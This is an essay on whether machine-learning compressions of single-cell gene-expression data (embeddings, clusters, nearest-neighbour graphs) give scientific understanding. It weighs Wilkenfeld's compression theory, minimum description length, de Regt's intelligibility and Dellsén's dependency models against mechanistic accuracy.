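# Does Machine-Learning Compression of Data Give Scientific Understanding? Intelligibility and Mechanistic Accuracy

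## High-dimensional data, its compressed forms, and the question of understanding

In many sciences, especially biology, researchers now measure thousands of properties of each item they study. Data with many variables for each item are called high-dimensional. Researchers use machine learning, in which a program derives a rule or a description from examples, to compress these data into something a person can take in, such as a picture or a list of types. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether the compressed version gives anyone scientific understanding. It can show how a system works, or it can show only how the measurements happened to be distributed or how the program happened to arrange them.

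### A table nobody can read

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each of many individual cells. A cell copies a gene into RNA when it uses that gene, so the counts are a rough record of what each cell was doing when the researcher broke it open. The result is a table in which each row is a cell, each column is a gene, and each entry is the number of RNA copies of that gene detected in that cell.

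Suppose the table has 10,000 cells and 20,000 genes. A public data set of about this size, 10x Genomics' *PBMCs from a Healthy Donor*, contains 10,194 white blood cells from one volunteer, with a median of 2,152 genes and 7,697 RNA molecules detected per cell. With 20,000 columns, nearly nine in ten entries in a typical row are therefore zero.

The table has 200 million entries, and reading one every second without stopping would take more than six years. A bigger problem is that a single entry means very little. The chemistry captures only some of the RNA in a cell, so a zero may mean either that the gene was silent or that its few copies were missed. *SEACells infers transcriptional and epigenomic cellular states from single-cell genomics data* attributes the extreme sparsity and noise of such tables to this low capture rate. Biologists want to know which cells resemble each other, and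 in which genes. Ten thousand cells make about 50 million pairs, and comparing each pair involves 20,000 genes.

The table is large, but it is still a sparse sample. If every gene could only be on or off, there would be 2^20,000 possible cells, a number about six thousand digits long, but the table holds only ten thousand cells. Eckmann and Tlusty (2021), in *Dimensional Reduction in Complex Living Systems*, call this problem by its usual name, the curse of dimensionality. As variables are added, the space of possibilities grows so fast that any realistic sample is sparse.

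### Five shorter versions

Analysts compress single-cell data considerably before anyone looks at a result. According to *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data*, the standard workflow is to adjust the counts for each cell's total number of molecules, take logarithms, and keep the 1,000 to 5,000 most variable of the 20,000 genes. Analysts then combine those genes into 30 to 100 composite variables, usually choosing the number by rule of thumb.

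How the data are compressed depends on what the biologist wants to see. A map, or embedding, replaces the 20,000 numbers for each cell with two, which place it as a dot on a page, close to similar cells. Categories go further and leave one label per cell. An algorithm sorts the cells into clusters, and a biologist names the clusters using genes typical of known cell types. If the sample contains cells at different stages of development, an algorithm can also order them from least to most mature, even though the researcher collected them all at once. A network records links instead of positions, for example between genes that tend to be active in the same cells.

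The fifth form comes from neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions whose settings a program adjusts during training. Engineers can train a network to compress each cell's row into a narrow layer of, say, fifty numbers and rebuild the row from them. These numbers describe the cell, but unlike the table's columns they have no names, and nobody decided in advance what each should stand for.

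A given table has no single correct compressed form. *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities* compared several algorithms on gene activity data, each at many output sizes. Different settings brought out different biological signals, and the paper recommends using many of them.

Many of the maps and categories are built from another object, the nearest-neighbour graph. To build it, a program treats each cell as a point whose coordinates are its composite variables, measures the straight-line distances between points, and links each cell to the k cells closest to it. In Seurat, a widely used software package, k is 20 by default, according to *Integrated analysis of multimodal single-cell data*. That paper's own method gave very similar results for any k from 10 to 50. For the blood table, the graph replaces 50 million distances with 200,000 links.

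The graph records which cells are near each other and drops nearly everything else, including how far apart two unlinked cells are. It also links every cell to twenty neighbours, even when the sample contains fewer than twenty others of its type. If a rare type has only twelve cells, each can link to at most eleven others of that type, so at least nine of its links must go to cells of other types. Anything later built on the graph inherits those links.

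### What compression leaves out

Some compression is lossless, meaning that a computer can restore the original exactly. Since most of the blood table is zeros, a program can store only the nonzero entries and their positions without losing anything. General-purpose tools such as gzip similarly give repeated stretches a shorter code. Laboratories need lossless compression because sequencing data take up so much space. *BUSZ*, which presents a compressed file format for single-cell experiments, puts the raw data at about two terabytes per million cells, or about 20 gigabytes for the cells in the table here. But a compressed file is no easier to read than the table, and if anything it is harder.

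A shorter description of data does not by itself help a reader understand it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes this point with Kepler, whose laws compressed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets and advanced understanding, but a more compact encoding of those records would not have done so.

The five forms above are all lossy, meaning that nobody can fully recover the table from them, but losing detail makes them usable. Eckmann and Tlusty recall Lewis Carroll's map on the scale of a mile to the mile, which is perfectly detailed and of no practical use. Their scientific example is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It has thousands of atoms, yet two numbers, its catalytic rate and its affinity for the molecule it works on, are enough to describe the dynamics of many reactions. Which details one can safely drop depends on the question, and someone who wants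 to simulate how that molecule docks onto the enzyme needs the atoms.

*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* defines a description as compressed when the model, its parameters and whatever the model leaves unexplained are together shorter than a list of every case. Sorting 10,000 blood cells into ten clusters, for example, reduces the table to ten average rows and 10,000 labels, or about 210,000 numbers, a thousandth of the original. But that count leaves out the differences between cells that share a label, which the definition includes. Some of those differences are noise and some may be biology, and the labels don't show how much is which.

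### Patterns and mechanisms

A pattern is a regularity in the measurements. A mechanism consists of the parts of a system and what they do to one another. For example, a protein made from one gene attaches to the DNA near a second gene and switches it on. Suppose that two genes, A and B, rise and fall together across the table. Perhaps A switches on B, B switches on A, or a third gene drives both. The sample may also mix two kinds of cell, one that uses both genes heavily and one that uses neither, with the genes varying independently within each kind. Or the chemistry may have worked better on some cells and the adjustment for this was poor. All of these explanations would produce the same link between A and B in a network, so we can't tell from the link alone which is right. Silencing A in living cells and then counting the RNA of B would help distinguish them.

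Some ease of compression tells us nothing about biology at all. Eckmann and Tlusty use a mathematical result, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, to show this. Any m points, whatever they represent and however many variables describe them, fit into a space of

d = (8/ε²) ln m

dimensions with every distance right to within a fraction ε. For 10,000 cells and an error of 10 per cent, d is about 7,400. Squeezing 20,000 columns into 7,400 is therefore no discovery about blood; it would work for random numbers. Eckmann and Tlusty conclude that when data fit into far fewer dimensions than this, some underlying mechanism is responsible. With cell data that inference needs care. A difference between two days' laboratory work, if it shifts half the cells in the same direction, also makes a table easier to shorten.

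Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who build such models, take a similar view in *Opinion and perspectives on artificial intelligence biology*. They write that current models are very good at compressing biological data and extracting predictive associations, but that "such compression is not equivalent to mechanism". For a mechanism, they also ask for experiments that deliberately change (perturb) the system, results that carry over to other species, agreement with established biochemistry, and hypotheses that can be tested in a laboratory.

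### Predicting, explaining and understanding

Prediction means getting the right answer for a case one has not yet seen, and explanation means saying why something happened. Understanding belongs to a person, who grasps how the parts of a subject fit together and can reason with that grasp. One can easily exist without another. A program trained on labelled blood cells may correctly name the type of every new cell without anyone learning why the cells differ, and a textbook can contain a correct explanation that no one has read.

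Researchers disagree about how far prediction alone will take biology. De Lorenzo (2024) recounts in *The principle of uncertainty in biology* that molecular biologists long assumed they had to understand the principles before they could develop applications. Machine learning now lets them go straight to the application. The Biologist's *The new era of predictive biology* welcomes this change. It makes prediction the core task of a biological study, prioritizes the information two phenomena share over direct causation, and expects understanding to arise from predictive power.

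Genes A and B show the problem with relying on that. The activity of A predicts the activity of B under every one of the explanations above, but a drug that blocks A will change B only if A acts on B. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* is more optimistic than most papers about extracting causal models from predictive ones, but it still expects the extracted models to miss confounders (hidden common causes) often, and it concludes that "predictive accuracy is no guarantee for good explanations". Zhang and colleagues think prediction and explanation may advance separately, and that a good predictor is worth having even if it explains nothing. That seems right, as long as nobody presents the predictor as an account of how the cell works.

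Someone looking at a compressed form of data may come to understand the form rather than the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the philosopher John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. Someone using a street map of Midtown Manhattan normally thinks about the streets, and the map is only the vehicle. If they studied the map's colours and lettering instead, the map would become the object. Nobody confuses the two in this case, because the map can be checked against the streets. A biologist who notices a gap between two groups of dots on a map of blood cells has no such easy check, and may mistake a feature of the picture for a fact about the cells.

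### Laws, and why biology has so few

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science had a definite account of explanation and were wary of talking about understanding. On the account that Carl Hempel made influential, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and the starting conditions. For example, we explain why a metal bar rusted by deducing the rusting from the moisture in the air, the bar's composition, and a law connecting such conditions with rust. Hempel distrusted the sense of understanding because a poor explanation can produce it just as well as a good one. On this view, a person understands an event by having the deduction, and some philosophers still hold that a correct explanation is both necessary and sufficient for understanding.

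Physics supplies the best examples. An oar looks bent where it enters the water because light changes direction at the surface. Snell's law describes this change, and the law itself follows from Maxwell's equations. The preprint *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) uses the oar example, then discusses why biology has so few like it.

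Lawrence and colleagues name three features that make living things hard to predict. The first is multidimensionality, meaning that an organism has a huge number of components at many scales, and a model of one part may fail on a closely related question. A mechanical model of the heart can describe blood flow well and still get heart disease wrong, because it leaves out changes in gene activity. The second, which they call conditionality, is that living systems alter their behaviour, sometimes drastically, when their surroundings change, so a drug's effect in a dish does not carry over directly to an animal or a patient. The third is emergence. Biologists know the chemistry of every amino acid in a protein, but it has proved hard to work out from this the shape into which the protein folds. Lawrence and colleagues treat emergence as relative to the observer, since a property stops being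 emergent once someone learns to predict it from the parts. They suspect that all this stems from what the physicist Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility, meaning that for some processes the only way to learn the outcome is to run through every step.

These are good reasons to doubt that biologists will often deduce what a cell does from a few laws, but weaker reasons to give up on explanation. Biologists routinely explain without laws, by saying which parts do what and then interfering with a part to check. The failure of Hempel's model in biology doesn't undermine this kind of explanation, and a compressed description has to be measured against it.

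### The proposal of Lawrence and colleagues

Lawrence and colleagues justify machine learning in biology by the scarcity of laws there. A learned model needs no law as a premise; it only has to agree with observations, including new ones. They argue that such a model can aid understanding without explaining anything, and they use three ideas from recent philosophy to show how. Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that understanding can consist in compression, so that a person who understands can regenerate a lot of information from a little. Henk de Regt holds that it can consist in intelligibility, the ability to foresee a theory's consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Finnur Dellsén holds that it can consist in having a good model of what depends on what.

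Maps and clusters of cells do well by the first two standards because they are compact and a biologist can reason with them at a glance. The preprint also describes machine learning as an effective way of illuminating the mechanisms of cell biology, a few lines before it warns that the plots may lose subtle but crucial features and that clusters can hide continuous change. The step from the first two standards to mechanisms is doubtful, because a picture can be compact and easy to reason with but contain no causal relations.

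The 2026 journal version, *Understanding Biology with Machine Learning*, keeps the three ideas but treats them more cautiously. It first criticizes researchers for often overinterpreting embeddings, clusters and attributions (scores for how much each input contributed to a model's output) and leaving dependencies unstated. It now counts compression as achieved when a model's inductive biases (the assumptions its designers build in before training) encode real biological structure and the result agrees with known biology. It requires dependency modelling to make the relations among the parts explicit and so guide prediction and intervention.

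The requirement about intervention is an improvement because a pattern alone cannot meet it. Agreement with known biology is a weaker test than it looks. If a map of blood cells separates all the familiar types, that is some reason to trust it about those types, but much less reason to believe that a small, unfamiliar cluster next to them is a real cell type, which would be the new finding.

A simpler description is sometimes also more accurate. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that when an algorithm has lined up cells along a path of development, biologists may do better to use only the order of the cells and ignore their exact positions, since bursts of gene activity can distort the relation between distance along the path and time. Clustering, however, can make a description simpler but less accurate. Ten named types are much easier to think with than a continuum, but some cells are changing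 from one type into another, and there the algorithm draws a boundary that does not exist in the cells. Nothing in either result shows which is more faithful to the cell. Is a description that is easier to think with also right about the mechanism, and what evidence would show this?

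## The theory that understanding is compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defends a careful version of the claim that understanding a thing consists in having a compressed description of it. This claim may imply that a biologist with a good map of blood cells already understands them to some degree and needs no separate evidence about mechanisms. Whether it does depends on what counts as compression, and Wilkenfeld uses a measure from statistics called minimum description length.

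### Counting the bits

Minimum description length is a rule for choosing between hypotheses about a set of data. Write down the hypothesis, then write down the data for a reader who already has the hypothesis, and count the bits (binary digits) in both. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L stands for length in bits. The second term covers whatever the hypothesis leaves open, such as exceptions and noise.

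Three sequences of 1,000 binary digits can serve as examples. Each takes 1,000 bits to write out. The first alternates between 0 and 1, so the instruction "repeat 01 500 times" is enough to reproduce it. That instruction has 19 characters, or 152 bits at the usual eight bits per character. An instruction for a million digits would be only three characters longer.

The second sequence records 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. No short instruction will reproduce it, but a code can give common outcomes short names and rare ones long names. In the best such code an outcome with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so a head costs about 0.152 bits and a tail 3.322. (A code gets down to fractions of a bit by naming long runs of tosses together.) If 900 of the tosses came up heads, the data cost

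900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 469 bits.

The reader also has to know the bias. Stating the number of heads, from 0 to 1,000, takes about 10 bits, so the total is about 479 bits.

The third sequence comes from a fair coin. Heads and tails now take one bit each, so the data take 1,000 bits and nothing is saved. A better code would almost certainly not help. There are 2^1,000 possible sequences and fewer than 2^991 descriptions of 990 bits or less, so no code can shorten more than about one sequence in 500 by ten bits or more.

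How much a sequence can be compressed depends on which hypotheses someone tries. Half of the digits in the alternating sequence are ones, so anyone who treats them as coin tosses will take the coin to be fair and find no way to compress the sequence. It also depends on the description language, since a program in a terse language would take far fewer than 152 bits to describe the first sequence. Wilkenfeld, relying on a tutorial by the statistician Peter Grünwald, thinks the choice of language matters little as long as the language is expressive and the data are rich.

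The first term, L(H), guards against overfitting, which means mistaking the accidents of a sample for a rule. Wilkenfeld's example has 22 points scattered around a curve. A tenth-degree polynomial can fit them closely, but a quadratic with an error term will usually predict the next point better. The quadratic does not always take fewer bits, though. Wilkenfeld concedes in a footnote that someone who cares only about those 22 points would do better to store the tenth-degree polynomial than the quadratic and 22 separate errors. He accepts that this person understands those data better with the tenth-degree polynomial, but says that the quadratic is better when the aim is to see how the points fit into the wider world.

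In *Why We Care About Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann avoid the problem by scoring a model on future data, using past data only as a stand-in. Cell biologists have good reason to prefer this version, since a clustering may reflect quirks of one day's chemistry, and only cells from another day or laboratory would reveal this.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

According to Wilkenfeld, one person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that the first can use a shorter, accurate description to generate more information about it, of a kind useful in that context. The object can be almost anything, including an event, a painting or a theory. He treats non-comparative statements such as "she understands logic" as derived from these comparisons between people. A student may understand logic well enough to pass a course but not well enough to chair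 a logic programme.

In his terms, the person has a stored representation paired with a process for unpacking it. The unpacked information must be of the right kind, such as information about proofs or causes, and the context determines which kind that is. Someone who recites the fonts in a logic textbook produces information about logic of a sort, but not the kind an examiner wants. A person earns credit for producing more of the right kind, even if nobody needs the particular item at the time. She also needs some sense of which items matter, because otherwise someone who listed everything indiscriminately would rank above someone who answered the question.

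The representation must be accurate, and it must not generate too much that is false. Wilkenfeld adds the second condition because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a person who believed one contradiction would otherwise have a tiny representation that generated everything. Finally, the description should be short, as measured by the two-part total above.

Wilkenfeld's main example is a proof. A student cramming for an exam may have memorised a derivation of De Morgan's laws (rules about how "not" combines with "and" and "or") that runs to 20 or 30 steps. Wilkenfeld, who has taught logic, could not recite it, but he can rebuild it from the basic rules and some strategies. He also recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole proof that a logical system was sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. If this student had forgotten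 one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. A seasoned logician could work out the missing step, although she too would be stuck if she forgot the rules of the system or how to do a proof by induction. All of them can produce a proof, but they differ in how much they have to remember to do it.

Similarly, one student of blood has memorized which genes mark each type of cell, while another knows that B cells make antibodies and can work out that they use the genes for antibody chains.

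A commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that "useful knowledge" would work as well as compression. Wilkenfeld replied that real understanding has to yield something new. Anyone who cares how much new information a person can get from a given amount of stored information already cares about compression.

### Codes no person could use

A computer might shorten a proof by noting that certain strings of symbols recur, but nobody would call that understanding the proof. Wilkenfeld answers that his definition is about people, and hardly anyone could store a proof that way. He thinks people who can use this kind of compression often gain some understanding. For example, knowing that the next patch of paint is probably some shade of blue helps a viewer understand Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*.

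Logic provides a harder case for the compression theory. A single connective, the Sheffer stroke, can replace all the usual ones ("and", "or", "not", "if"), where A↑B means "not both A and B". The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that a system with only the stroke is more unified than the ordinary one but much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only memorise such a system by brute force, so for them it compresses nothing. Queloz and Beckmann reply by counting bits. The vocabulary shrinks to one connective, but nearly everything anyone wants to express gets longer. For example, "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Their reply is better because it depends on total length, not on what people happen to find difficult.

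Neither reply deals with the case of Brahe's planetary records rewritten in shorthand, which people can use but which adds nothing to their understanding of the planets. Wilkenfeld could say that the shorthand yields only positions Brahe had already recorded, while Kepler's laws also yield next year's, which astronomers want. That seems right, but it appeals to the usefulness of the information, not to brevity. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that one can compress the same data by grasping very different structures, some in the planets and some only in the notation. They therefore call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding and refuse to equate the two.

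### One cause, and nothing to compress

Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long. She seems to understand his lateness perfectly well, although a single causal fact leaves nothing to compress. He answers that his wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better because she can say what makes meetings overrun and how he probably felt. His definition requires only that comparison between the two. But the comparison does not explain where the daughter's own understanding comes from, and Wilkenfeld says only that his account can allow her some.

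The number of bits a fact saves is a poor guide to how much it explains, and this matters more in medicine than in family life. A doctor who learns that one changed letter in a haemoglobin gene causes a patient's sickle-cell disease has the most important fact about the case, though that fact is very short.

A bit count also cannot distinguish a cause from a correlation. Suppose that genes A and B are each switched on in half of 1,000 cells, and that they agree (both on or both off) in 900. Listing them separately takes 2,000 bits. Listing A first takes 1,000 bits, and listing B for a reader who already has A takes only 469, by the same arithmetic as for the biased coin. This saves 531 bits, apart from the few needed to state the percentages. By the counting argument about fair coins, a saving that large all but rules out coincidence. But listing B first gives the same total, and the saving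 is the same whichever causal explanation is true.

Some researchers hope to do better with richer data. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell 2023) mentions the hypothesis that a description is shorter when it gives the cause before the effect. In the example, both orders give descriptions of the same length, so the hypothesis cannot help there. Comparing the two orders also assumes that one of the two genes is the cause.

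Wilkenfeld would not see this as a refutation, since he denies that understanding always requires knowing causes. A person can understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand largely by grasping that it led to the First World War. He grants that if someone asks why an event happened, and means what caused it, only causal information will do. On his theory, then, whether understanding requires information about mechanisms depends on the context. If a drug developer wants to know how blocking A will affect B, a representation that cannot generate the answer gives her little understanding in that context, however short it is.

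### The accuracy clause

Wilkenfeld keeps the word "accurate" in the definition until there is good reason to remove it, having argued elsewhere that accuracy makes understanding better. Readers who believe that false theories can give understanding, a much-debated view, can delete it. Minimum description length does not require accuracy either, since on Wilkenfeld's reading of Grünwald the method is fairly neutral on whether the winning hypothesis is true or merely the best description of the available data.

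That word matters a lot for classifying blood cells. Suppose a biologist sorts them into ten types, and one of the boundaries between types does not exist in the body. With the clause, her scheme loses credit because it is inaccurate, and somebody still has to find out whether the boundary is real. Without the clause, the ten types may give her understanding as long as they help her generate useful information. In either case, she cannot infer that the boundary exists from the shortness of the scheme.

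### Maps that cannot give the data back

Minimum description length is lossless, because the second term counts the bits needed to specify every detail that the hypothesis leaves open. Lossy compression drops that term, or most of it. For the biased coin, a lossy description would be "900 heads in 1,000 tosses", which takes about 10 bits instead of 479 and fits roughly 10^140 different sequences. This is all someone needs to bet on the next toss, but it omits the order of the tosses, which they would need to check whether the tails came in clumps, perhaps because the person tossing got tired.

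A map of cells is lossy in the same way. The best estimate of a cell's gene counts from the map is the average for the cells around its dot, which describes a typical cell from that region rather than that particular cell. If the theory required recovering all the data, maps and categories would count as giving almost no understanding.

But Wilkenfeld asks only for useful information, and a category can do quite well by that standard. An immunologist who is told that a cell is a B cell can infer that it probably belongs to the antibody-making line, and can name a dozen genes it is likely to be using. Most of this information comes from her training, which the label helps her recall. An unfamiliar cluster has no literature behind it, so she can infer little more from its label than the average of its members. This seriously limits the theory's support for new, machine-made categories.

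According to Lawrence and colleagues, a person understands more if she can generate more from the same amount stored, or if she can generate the same amount while storing less. They say that cell maps fit this theory well because of the emphasis on compression, but that addresses only the storage half. Low storage alone doesn't show understanding, since storing nothing would take the least. They do name a check on the other half, which is that biologists who label clusters by hand also find out whether the compression has kept what matters biologically. Like any test against known biology, this check provides little information about unfamiliar cell types.

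Morales Carbonell thinks that earlier work on understanding failed to distinguish compression in general from summary, which keeps only the features of interest. What makes a good summary depends on the task, and for some tasks a summary works as well as a lossless version. However, a summary leaves out information, so although one can expand it into something that looks complete, one cannot be certain that the result matches the original.

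He adds that we cannot in general measure how much a representation has lost, because we would need a complete representation to compare it with. This is true of the table of blood cells, because the cells are gone and no one can recover the RNA that the chemistry missed. But we can measure what a map leaves out by comparing it with the table, which still exists.

### Understanding as a compressible graph

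Morales Carbonell's own proposal combines compression with an older idea, that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. On his account, the content of a person's understanding has the form of a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. He describes the person's state by four items, ⟨G_I, G_E, M, D⟩. G_I is the person's internal graph or graphs, G_E is the structure of the thing itself, M is a mapping between the two, and D is what the person is able to do with the internal graph. He offers this as a necessary condition for understanding and leaves open what would be sufficient.

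This makes several vague notions measurable. Accuracy is how closely the internal graph matches the external one, depth is the density of links, and robustness is how many links a person could lose before the graph split into separate pieces. The crammer's proof is a chain in which each step depends on the one before, so losing one link breaks it.

An internal graph can be a compressed version of its target, and a person can then compress the graph further. Morales Carbonell illustrates this second compression with four points, a, b, c and d, and the links a–b, b–c, a–c and c–d. A shorter description is "all four link to one another, except a–d and b–d". Like the coin example, this description consists of a general statement and a list of corrections. Someone who kept only the general statement would wrongly believe that a and b link to d.

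Sorting cells into clusters compresses the nearest-neighbour graph in a similar way, but leaves out the corrections. Suppose that the 10,000 blood cells fall into ten equal clusters and that every link stays inside one. Naming any one of 10,000 cells takes 13.3 bits, so the graph's 200,000 links take about 2.7 million. A reader who has the cluster labels needs only 10 bits for each link, because the neighbour must be one of 1,000 cells. The labels save about 660,000 bits and take 33,000 to state, so clustering compresses the graph by roughly a quarter. Even in this ideal case, the labels omit the other three quarters of the description, which records which cells are neighbours within each cluster.

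Morales Carbonell raises most of the objections to his account himself. Graph theory includes many theorems that have no bearing on understanding. Whether human minds store anything like graphs is an empirical question, on which he has suggestive but indirect evidence. He also allows that a more compressed graph may be worse for some tasks, and that how well connected a graph is may sometimes matter more than how short it is. He therefore ties understanding to compression less tightly than Wilkenfeld does.

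A bigger worry is that he lets the links be causal, logical or spatial. A network of similar cells and a network of genes that switch each other on are both graphs that can be compressed, but only the second describes a mechanism. The mapping to the external graph should distinguish them. But he admits that a person may have no way to get information about the external graph, and in cell biology that graph is often what researchers are trying to find.

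### Persons and programs

Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a state of persons. On his account, a scientist who knows only which button starts a program understands very little, while one who remembers the results of a calculation and can reason from them understands a good deal. Lawrence and colleagues extend the idea to AI systems. They argue that neural networks work better when their design lets them discard irrelevant information, and apply this to AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

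Wilkenfeld dismissed codes that no person could use by pointing out that his theory is about persons. Extending the theory to programs rules out that reply, and gzip would then seem to understand whatever it shortens. Anyone who wants to credit a network with understanding proteins therefore needs another test. *Why We Care About Understanding* proposes asking whether the compression follows the structure of the subject itself or only regularities in how the data represent it.

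## Intelligibility and accuracy as separate standards

The length of a description in bits does not show whether it captures how a cell works or only the regularities in the measurements. Henk de Regt judges a theory by what scientists can do with it, while Finnur Dellsén judges a model by whether it gets the dependencies right. A description can do well by either standard and badly by the other.

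### What a scientist can foresee

By De Regt's criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if, in at least one of its representations, they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. For example, kinetic theory describes a gas as many tiny particles flying about and bouncing off the walls of their container. Anyone who has this picture can see that heating a sealed tin raises the pressure, because the particles hit the walls harder and more often. They need an equation only to work out that heating the gas from 27°C to 127°C raises the pressure by a third.

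The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, notes that he offers this criterion only as a sufficient condition, so theories may be intelligible in other ways. He defines intelligibility more broadly as the value scientists attach to whichever qualities of a theory make it easier to use, such as simplicity, familiarity, a causal story or a picture. De Regt examines nearly three centuries of physics and finds that none of these qualities worked in every case.

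According to de Regt's *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* (2018), a theory is intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully, so no theory is intelligible in itself. De Regt and Dieks (2003) also argue, in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, that a theory's intelligibility can change over time. The same goes for compressed data. On a map where an immunologist recognises the B cells, a physicist may see only coloured clusters.

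De Regt distinguishes this ability from the feeling of having understood, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also doesn't think prediction is enough for understanding. He and Dieks imagine an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly but gives no hint of how it does so, and they deny that it would be a scientific theory. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) uses the oracle to argue that neuroscientists have given up understanding for better predictions.

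On de Regt's account, scientists need an explanation to understand a phenomenon. The explanation must rest on an intelligible theory, fit the observations and be internally consistent, but it need not be true. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that just-so stories, made up to fit the facts, seem able to meet these conditions. This is a serious worry for maps of cells. A biologist who sees a bridge of dots between two groups can say that cells of one type are turning into the other. That story is consistent and fits the picture, but it would fit just as well if each dot on the bridge were two cells that the machine had captured together and counted as one.

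Lawrence and colleagues say such maps are intelligible, but a map has few consequences to foresee beyond roughly where a new cell will land.

### What depends on what

Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that someone understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependencies, or the dependencies of the parts that matter in the context. On his account, the more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands the phenomenon.

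Dellsén defines a model as a structure together with a key to what each part represents. The Lotka-Volterra equations, for example, become an ecological model only when someone reads one variable as the number of predators and another as the number of prey. A dependency model represents what the phenomenon depends on and what depends on it. Many of these relations are causal, but Dellsén allows others. Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on Socrates' death, though the death arguably did not cause it. The model should also show which things do not depend on each other.

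A model is less accurate when it contains a dependency that does not exist, and less comprehensive when it leaves out one that does. Suppose ten regulatory links connect a group of genes. One biologist draws only the four that experiments have confirmed and marks the rest as unknown. Another uses a statistical method that draws twelve links, eight of them real. The first model contains no errors but covers only 40 per cent of the links. The second covers 80 per cent, but a third of its links are false.

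On Dellsén's account, either biologist might understand more, because a person can gain understanding by giving up some accuracy or comprehensiveness if the other improves enough. He doesn't say how much improvement is enough, and I doubt there could be a general rule. Someone who must choose a single gene to target with a drug should prefer the four links, while someone looking for candidates to test next should prefer the twelve.

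His account also allows understanding without explanation. The fine-structure constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, and no accepted theory explains its value. If the value has no explanation, physicists who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better without having explained anything. Similarly, a biologist who learns that blocking gene A leaves gene B unchanged improves her model of B without explaining B's activity.

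Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that Dellsén's account does not ensure that the dependencies a person grasps are suitably related to scientific models, and that it overlooks how often scientific understanding involves knowing a model's limits. Users of cell maps need to know these limits, since someone who doesn't know which distances to distrust may mistake an artefact for a dependency.

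A nearest-neighbour graph is not a dependency model of the blood by Dellsén's standard, because two B cells can be nearly identical without either depending on the other.

### Two dimensions of one understanding

Wilkenfeld's *MUDdy understanding* (2015), written before his compression theory, treats accuracy and intelligibility as independent dimensions on which the same state of understanding can be better or worse. For him, a representation, such as a statement or a map, is accurate to the extent that the world resembles what it depicts. He attributes intelligibility to a person's understanding, not to a theory, and includes in it anything that the understanding enables her to do or correctly infer.

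Wilkenfeld's case for accuracy starts with astronomy. He says that when Copernicus first put the sun at the centre, his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older, earth-centred system, and that sixteenth-century astronomers could do little with either system except predict. If usefulness is all that counts, Ptolemy's followers understood the planets' apparent backward motion better than the Copernicans did. De Regt and his colleague Victor Gijsbers accept this conclusion. Wilkenfeld replies that a theory of understanding would be preferable if it also recognised something better in the Copernican view, which seems right.

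Wilkenfeld then imagines a world in which people use detailed laws to predict the future from animal livers and are always right by luck. De Regt and Gijsbers answer that such a theory would fail as soon as anyone acted on it, because no causal connection links livers to events. Wilkenfeld replies that the luck could extend to actions. This is far-fetched, and de Regt and Gijsbers make the more useful point for biology, that acting on a theory is a much harder test than predicting with it.

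Wilkenfeld's case for ability uses simulated termites that clear a landscape of wood chips by following a few rules. Each termite walks at random until it meets a chip. If it is already carrying a chip, it drops it. Otherwise, it picks up the new one. Then it starts again. Someone can know these rules and still not see how the chips get cleared until she runs the simulation. Wilkenfeld thinks that a scientist who can run it understands better, even if she learns no new explanatory facts.

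How much intelligibility and accuracy each matter depends on the context. A bridge builder needs intelligibility more, while accuracy matters more to the author of a physics textbook. On Wilkenfeld's view, though, inaccuracy is a defect even when nobody cares about it. The two dimensions are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Accurate about the mechanism | Not accurate about the mechanism |
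|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | The double helix of DNA | The phlogiston theory of burning |
| Not intelligible | The termite rules, before anyone runs them | The Benedict-Webb-Rubin equation for gases |

In the double helix, each base on one strand pairs with a particular base on the other. A biologist can see without calculation that each strand could serve as a template for a new partner, and experiments later confirmed that cells copy DNA this way.

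Burning uses up oxygen, but eighteenth-century chemists thought it released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. They could still predict that a candle in a closed jar would go out, because they thought the air could hold only so much phlogiston. Yu and Petkov (2024), in *Don’t get it wrong! On understanding and its negative phenomena*, distinguish misunderstanding from a lack of understanding. The phlogiston chemists misunderstood burning, while someone who can't make sense of the termite rules only lacks understanding.

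The Benedict-Webb-Rubin equation relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas through eight constants, which engineers fit to measurements. It is useful for prediction, but it does not describe molecules, and few people could guess its consequences without a computer. Many machine-learned models of cells are in a similar position. They can predict well, but that alone doesn't make them intelligible or mechanistically accurate.

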